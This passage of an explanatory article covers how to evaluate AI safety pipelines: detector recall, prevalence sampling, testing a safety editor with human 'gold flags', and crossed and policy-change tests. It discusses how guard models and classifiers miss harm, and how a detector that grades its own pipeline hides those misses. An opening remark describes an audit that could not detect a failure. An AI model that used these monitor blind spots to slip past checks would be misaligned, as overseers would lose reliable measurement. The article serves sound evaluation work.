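Theodoro left out another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting them all as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. The experiment used a single test system. Theodoro could also make the better method fail in simulations where the logs were missing more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The intervals hardly widened, so an auditor could not have noticed the failure from the results.

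The shop could compare its detector's flags with customer complaints, since a customer may object to contempt that every model misses. But customers are more likely to complain about blatant insults, which the detector also finds easily, so this estimate of the total would probably be too low as well. Capture–recapture is still useful as a warning, because if it suggests poor recall, the true recall is probably worse.

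### How platforms measure prevalence

Large platforms need to know how much forbidden content users see, whether or not anyone reports it. The usual measure is *prevalence*:

> prevalence = views of violating content ÷ all views

A violating post that a million people see therefore counts for far more than one that nobody sees. Wei and colleagues report that Facebook, YouTube and Snap publish figures of this kind.

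*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Pinterest has run every day for more than a year. Each day the system draws a random sample of posts, favoring popular and risky-looking ones. It then corrects for this, so if a post was ten times as likely as usual to be selected, its views count a tenth as much.

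The risk scores come from Pinterest's own enforcement models, but they affect only which posts are sampled, not whether a post is judged to violate the policy. Posts with low scores can still be selected. Sampling by risk score raised the share of violating posts in the samples by 6 to 11 times. In a simulation, making the scores much less accurate widened the confidence interval by 63% but left the estimate essentially unbiased.

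A language model labels the sampled posts from the written policy, and people check a random subset. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are of violating content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its finds will be false. When its error rates are known, the platform can correct for them:

> true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (R − f)

As before, f is the share of acceptable content that the labeller flags, and R is its recall. If f is 0.1% and R is 90%, a measured prevalence of 0.19% corresponds to a true prevalence of 0.1%.

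Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports, which is a reason not to rely on reports alone. Pinterest keeps the absolute prevalence figures secret, so outsiders can't tell how common violations are on the platform. The figures also exclude any harm that the written policy doesn't cover.

The shop could sample its delivered replies in the same way to estimate how much harm reaches customers. The total would mix the detector's misses with the editor's failures, but the shop can separate the two by recording whether each reply was edited.

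### Measuring recall again on edited text

A detector's recall on drafts may not hold for the re-check, because the editor has already cleaned up the text and perhaps made it more polite. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns more generally that a judge's error rates depend on what it reads, so an operator can't assume that rates measured on one system's output apply to another's.

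Detection rates vary widely between collections of text. In tests for *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 96% of the unsafe responses in one public test set within their first six sentences, but only 48% in another. Its F1 scores on complete responses were 89% and 59%, so how late the harm appeared doesn't fully explain the difference. None of these test sets consisted of edited text.

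*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did compare a classifier with people before and after editing. It studied *knowledge editing*, which changes a model's internal weights to stop it giving particular harmful answers. This method edits the model rather than a finished reply, but it raises the same question of whether a classifier still works on the resulting text.

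Their classifier was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two people independently labelled responses by the model Qwen2-7B to 100 test items and settled their disagreements by discussion. The classifier agreed with their labels in 95% to 98% of cases in every test. The table shows most of the results. DINM and FT-M are the two editing methods.

| Responses | Unsafe according to the classifier | Unsafe according to people | Agreement |
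|---|---|---|---|
| English, before editing | 84 | 88 | 96% |
| English, after DINM | 7 | 3 | 96% |
| Chinese, after DINM in Chinese | 5 | 3 | 98% |
| Chinese, after DINM in English | 3 | 2 | 97% |
| English, after FT-M | 31 | 29 | 98% |
| Chinese, after FT-M in Chinese | 82 | 82 | 96% |

Dong and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that their evaluation is reliable. It is good evidence that unsafe responses fell overall after DINM, because both the classifier and the people found a very large drop. It is much weaker evidence about the classifier's recall, because people found only three unsafe English responses after DINM. A classifier that labelled everything safe would have agreed with them 97% of the time, slightly more often than the real one did.

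The same agreement rate also hides a change in the classifier's errors. Judging by the English counts, it missed four unsafe responses before DINM and raised no false alarms. Afterwards it caught all three unsafe responses but raised four false alarms. Three responses are too few to rule out a true recall as low as 30%.

The FT-M results are more informative because more harm remained. In English, the classifier apparently caught all 29 unsafe responses. It also did well in Chinese, but FT-M had removed so little harm there that the responses may not have differed much from the originals. People checked only Qwen2-7B, which Dong and colleagues chose because it was the least likely to break down after editing. Some of the other edited models just repeated a word, such as "Car. Car. Car.", instead of giving a real response.

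To measure the re-check's recall, an operator needs a sample with enough failed edits. The shop could take 400 edited replies at random, including attempts that the re-check rejected, and have people label them without seeing the re-check's results. Suppose the labellers find 40 unsafe replies, of which the re-check had flagged 16. Its recall on edited text is then 40%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 57%, compared with the shop's estimate of 67% for drafts. In the earlier formula for unsafe deliveries, r is 60%.

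## Measuring the editor without the detector

Even if the shop knows its detector's recall, it can't use its logs to measure how good its editor is, because the editor never receives the replies that the detector missed.

The shop can avoid this by supplying the flags itself. *Gold flags* are marks that people, rather than the detector under test, put on the unsafe parts of a text. In the refund draft, people would mark "you people never read the terms", which the detector missed, as well as "too stupid" and the employee's name and number.

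### Four inputs for the editor

A full test runs the same editor on four kinds of input.

| Test | What the editor receives | What a good editor does |
|---|---|---|
| Gold flags | Unsafe texts with all the harm marked by people | Removes the harm and keeps the rest |
| Detector's flags | The same texts with the detector's marks | Does nearly as well as with gold flags |
| Wrong flags | Texts with a mark on a harmless phrase | Leaves the harmless phrase alone |
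| Clean text | Acceptable texts with no marks | Returns them unchanged |

Each run should use the same settings, allow one attempt and leave out the re-check, because the re-check would hide some of the failed edits. If the detector doesn't flag a text in the second run, the original goes to the scorers unedited. Gold flags should have the same form as the detector's. For an editor like PolicyMem's, which receives the wording of a policy instead of marked words, the gold flag is the policy that people think the text breaks.

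The wrong-flag test shows how the editor handles a false alarm. If the shop marks "stupid" in the apology for a colleague's insult, a good editor returns the apology unchanged. The shop can also mark a harmless phrase in an insulting reply and leave the insult unmarked, to test whether the editor fixes harm that the detector didn't mark, which Presidio's anonymizer can't do.

Researchers don't always run this test. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) examines whether a model corrects its own wrong statement more readily when the statement appears to come from someone else. The experiment used only wrong statements, so it couldn't measure how often the same treatment makes a model "correct" a true one. The paper names that measurement as the natural next experiment.

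Clean text is a harder test for an editor than it sounds. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to make only grammar edits.

*CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of proofreading for Chinese professional writing that includes error-free paragraphs. In its results, needless edits made up a larger share of a system's output as the text got cleaner. With one system, 74% of the edits were right in paragraphs with only language errors, compared with 43% in paragraphs with only a factual error. The system corrected a similar share of the errors in both groups (63% and 67%), but the second group had less to fix, with at most one planted error per paragraph.

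Kai and colleagues knew where the errors were because they had planted most of them in verified text. The shop could easily get gold flags the same way, by adding insults to acceptable replies. But planted faults can be unrealistic. Two annotators each judged 71.5% of a sample of the planted errors natural, compared with 89.5% and 79.5% of real ones. So the shop should also include real drafts, especially ones its detector missed.

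### Scoring the edits

An independent judge, either people or a model that doesn't use the pipeline's criterion, scores each edit on whether it removes the harm, keeps the meaning, and avoids adding new harm. New harm might be an invented reason for refusing a refund, or a link to the wrong helpline. For personal data, a held-out adversary can test whether the harm is gone.

Safety, faithfulness to the harmless part of the request, and usefulness should have separate scores. *IntentionReasoner* (2025), which rewrites risky requests before a model answers them, has a judge combine all three into one rating out of 10. A combined rating can't distinguish a safe rewrite that loses the meaning from a faithful one that leaves some of the harm.

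*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) describes a system that suggests edits to abusive or careless arguments in online debates. Each edit has to pass separate checks on meaning, fluency and resemblance to human editing, and another classifier scores the appropriateness of the whole argument. That classifier also supplied part of the reward in training, so a high score from it would be weak evidence that the editor works. Ziegenbein and colleagues therefore added a human evaluation.

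#### Blind scoring of rewritten replies

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, show a good way to have people score rewrites, although they studied clarity rather than safety. AI agents often report their work using labels and file names that the person who requested it has never seen. A second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rewrote 256 such reports. No detector chose which ones to rewrite, so the study tested only the editor.

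A "reader" model, acting as the person who had requested the work, judged 52% of the original replies and 36% of the rewrites unusable. But the editor's instructions covered the main faults that the reader looked for, such as undefined names and unanswered requests, so the improvement might have been an artefact of their shared criteria.

Five annotators then judged the originals and rewrites of 83 replies. Each annotator saw only one version of a reply and didn't know which it was. The share of annotators who found a reply unusable fell from 52% for the originals to 32% for the rewrites. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 10 to 32 percentage points, so the annotators clearly preferred the rewrites, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

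Each annotator should see only one version, because someone who has read the clear version can use it to make sense of the unclear one. In moderation, a labeller who has just read an insult may still see it in the polite rewrite. But judging whether an edit kept the meaning requires reading both versions, so a moderation team could have one group score single versions for harm and a second group compare the pairs for meaning.

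A fall in the average failure rate can also hide damage to good replies. If a rewriting model repairs 60 replies and spoils 20 good ones, failures still fall by 40. About half of the originals in this study were already usable, so scoring them separately could test whether the editor damages clean text. As for new mistakes, a model that compared each reply with the agent's work record found an average of 1.41 errors and omissions in the originals and 1.13 in the rewrites. The same model also served as the reader, so this evidence is weaker than the annotators' verdicts.

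### Finding a mistake and fixing it

The clearest experiments that separate finding errors from fixing them concern mistakes in reasoning, not unsafe text. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, all generated by Google's PaLM 2. People marked the first wrong step in most of them, and a program marked the rest. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested at finding that step, was right only 53% of the time.

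Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of its mistake. Their system deleted the wrong step and everything after it, had the model write a different step, and let it continue from there. For comparison, they repeated this with randomly chosen locations.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
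|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

The true location of the mistake helped on every puzzle, but more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on each of the five puzzles, so the title's claim that models "can correct" their errors is somewhat overstated. Right answers could turn wrong even with the true location, because some solutions contain a mistake but still reach the right answer. How many did so is uncertain, since most puzzles started with only 45 right answers.

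The random locations test how the editor handles wrong flags. Given these, it fixed some answers, partly because any fresh attempt may succeed, but it did so less often than with the true locations and usually broke more right answers. Tyen and colleagues also simulated detectors that gave the true location some of the time and a wrong one otherwise. On most puzzles, the gains exceeded the losses once the detector was right about 60% to 70% of the time. The classifier they trained to find the location was right 6% to 38% of the time.

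#### When the model supplies the hint

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Li gave 500 school maths problems to each of three models and collected their wrong solutions. Each model then had to say whether its solution was correct, fix it without help, and fix it with a hint about which step was wrong.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with a hint |
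|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Hints hurt two of the three models in the table, though Li writes that they hurt all of them. DeepSeek went from 5 correct repairs to 8 with hints, which could easily be due to chance with only 30 solutions.

The two studies' results may differ because their hints came from different sources. Tyen and colleagues used the true locations of the mistakes, whereas Li had each model locate its own mistake. If the model picks the wrong step, the hint directs it to something that was already right. Li acknowledges this possibility and suggests testing locations marked by people. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the studies also used different models and problems, and Tyen's system removed the faulty step while Li's models could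 still see the whole wrong solution.

Li's figures also suggest that finding and fixing errors are partly separate skills, since Claude 3 Haiku detected the fewest errors but fixed the most without a hint. It may have fixed them by solving the problems again. The detection rates are hard to interpret, however, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that labeled every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

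More recent work supports the idea that a repair is less likely to succeed when the error is located wrongly. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight models write their reasoning in separate steps, find the first wrong step and restart from just before it. Restarts from before the first error were 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer as restarts from a later point. Three Claude models supplied the reference locations, some of which may be wrong. Errors that are easy to find may also be easy to fix, which would exaggerate the effect.

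A model looking for its own errors may repeat the misunderstanding that caused them. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) suggests this may be why Llama 3.1 8B was poor at finding its own earlier mistakes in a question-and-answer game. *RepoDebug* (2025) reports a similar weakness in debugging. Models were generally worse at locating errors than at writing plausible fixes, and they tended to report errors that didn't exist.

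When Samanta's models also had to identify which answers were wrong, they corrected 10.8% of the wrong answers and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. If those rates stayed the same, the process would spoil more answers than it corrected whenever fewer than about 27% of the first answers were wrong. Unsafe drafts are usually much rarer than that, so an editor with similar rates that checked every draft would also spoil more replies than it corrected.

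#### When the flag has no location

Many detectors return only a verdict. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told five models only whether their answers to 709 four-option multiple-choice questions were right or wrong. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would correct a third of its errors. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 corrected about 17%, GPT-4o 33%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. For most of the models, then, knowing that an answer was wrong was not enough to do better than guessing.

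The flags still raised accuracy, because models kept answers flagged as correct at least 97% of the time. A reliable "safe" verdict can help an editor in the same way, by identifying what to leave alone.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 correct clinical texts, about half of which contained a planted error. Telling the model which sentence was wrong raised its correction score, which measures similarity to the reference correction, from 0.67 to 0.72. This gain understates the value of telling it, because the 0.67 excludes texts for which the model offered no correction, and on its own it failed to flag about a third of the texts with errors. It also wrongly flagged 21% to 28% of the error-free material, depending on the prompt, which led to needless edits of routine statements.

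Most of these models are well behind current ones. Also, an editor can simply delete an insult, but to repair a proof it has to replace what is wrong with something right. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well a safety editor will perform, but the shop can use the same method.

### The crossed test

Suppose a team collects 1,000 unsafe replies and runs its editor twice, once with gold flags and once with its detector's flags. Both people and the detector then score all the resulting texts. In this invented example, the detector flags 72% of the unsafe replies, the editor repairs 92% of the replies it receives, and the same detector passes 60% of the failed edits when it re-checks them.

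| Flags | Safe according to people | Safe according to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gold flags | 920 (92%) | 968 (97%) |
| Detector's flags | 662 (66%) | 977 (98%) |

With gold flags, the editor receives all 1,000 replies and repairs 920. The detector accepts the repaired replies and 48 of the 80 failed edits. With the detector's flags, the editor receives 720 replies and repairs 662. The detector accepts the repaired replies, 35 of the 58 failed edits, and the 280 replies it originally missed.

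The editor caused the 8-point gap between 92% and a perfect score, because it failed even though people had marked the harm. The detector caused the 26-point drop from 92% to 66%, because the editor and the texts were the same in both runs. The columns differ because the detector, when used as the judge, wrongly accepted 48 texts in the first run and 315 in the second.

If the shop had only the detector's scores, it would conclude that the pipeline was almost perfect and that gold flags made it slightly worse. The human scores show that spending on the detector could help most. If the re-check withholds every text it rejects, the live pipeline delivers 315 unsafe replies. A perfect editor or a perfect re-check would lower that only to 280, but a perfect detector would lower it to 48.

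#### Are the missed replies as easy to repair?

The example assumes, perhaps optimistically, that the editor would also repair 92% of the missed replies if it received them. An editor can remove "too stupid" by deleting two words, but to remove polite contempt it may have to rewrite the sentence. If the editor repaired only 70% of the 280 missed replies, the gold-flag score would be 86%, and the detector would account for 20 points instead of 26.

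The shop can check this by splitting the gold-flag results into replies the detector flagged and replies it missed. If the editor does worse on the missed ones, a better detector will help less than you would expect from the 92%.

The example also assumes that the detector marks all the harm in the replies it flags, but it missed some in the refund draft. The shop can find such cases by comparing the two runs on the 720 flagged replies alone. If the editor repairs more of them with gold flags, the detector's marks are incomplete.

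### Changing one definition

The crossed test measures how much each component contributes to the failures, but it can't show which criteria the components share. To help identify them, the shop can run a *change test*, which alters the definition of one category in one component and repeats the crossed test to see which results change. If the components read the same policy file, the shop first has to give each its own copy.

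| Where the shop changes the definition | What may move | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Detector only | Its flags, and the human score with those flags | The human score with gold flags |
| Editor only | The human scores of the edits | The detector's flags on the original texts |
| Re-check only | The share of edits it rejects | The human scores of the edits |

Suppose the shop expands the detector's definition of an insult to include contempt expressed without rude words, and the detector then flags 80 of the 280 replies it had missed. If the editor repairs 92% of those as well, the human score with the detector's flags rises from 66% to 74%, while the score with gold flags stays at 92%. If the score with gold flags also changes, the editor is probably still using something from the detector, such as a cached copy of its policy.

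The detector's own score for the pipeline barely changes. If the detector still passes 60% of failed edits, it now accepts 974 of the 1,000 texts instead of 977, although 74 more of them are safe. Someone who relied on that score would conclude that the new definition had made the pipeline slightly worse.

Sometimes changing a component's policy text has no effect because the component doesn't use the text properly. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) removed only the rule that each unsafe text broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to follow custom policies, did so in only 36%.

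Image moderation has the same problem. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired the same images with policies that allowed them and policies that didn't. Models earned points on the main score only by handling such reversals correctly. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash 50.6, while a model that Song and colleagues had trained on similar pairs scored 72.1. If the shop's detector responds to policy changes like Llama Guard 4, rewriting its policy will have little effect, and the shop will need to retrain or replace the detector.

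Results can also change for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. *LPG* found that changing only the order of the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 82% to 74%. The shop should run a dummy change too, such as reordering the policy or rewording an unrelated category. If that moves the results as much as the new definition of an insult did, the change test hasn't shown anything about the definition.
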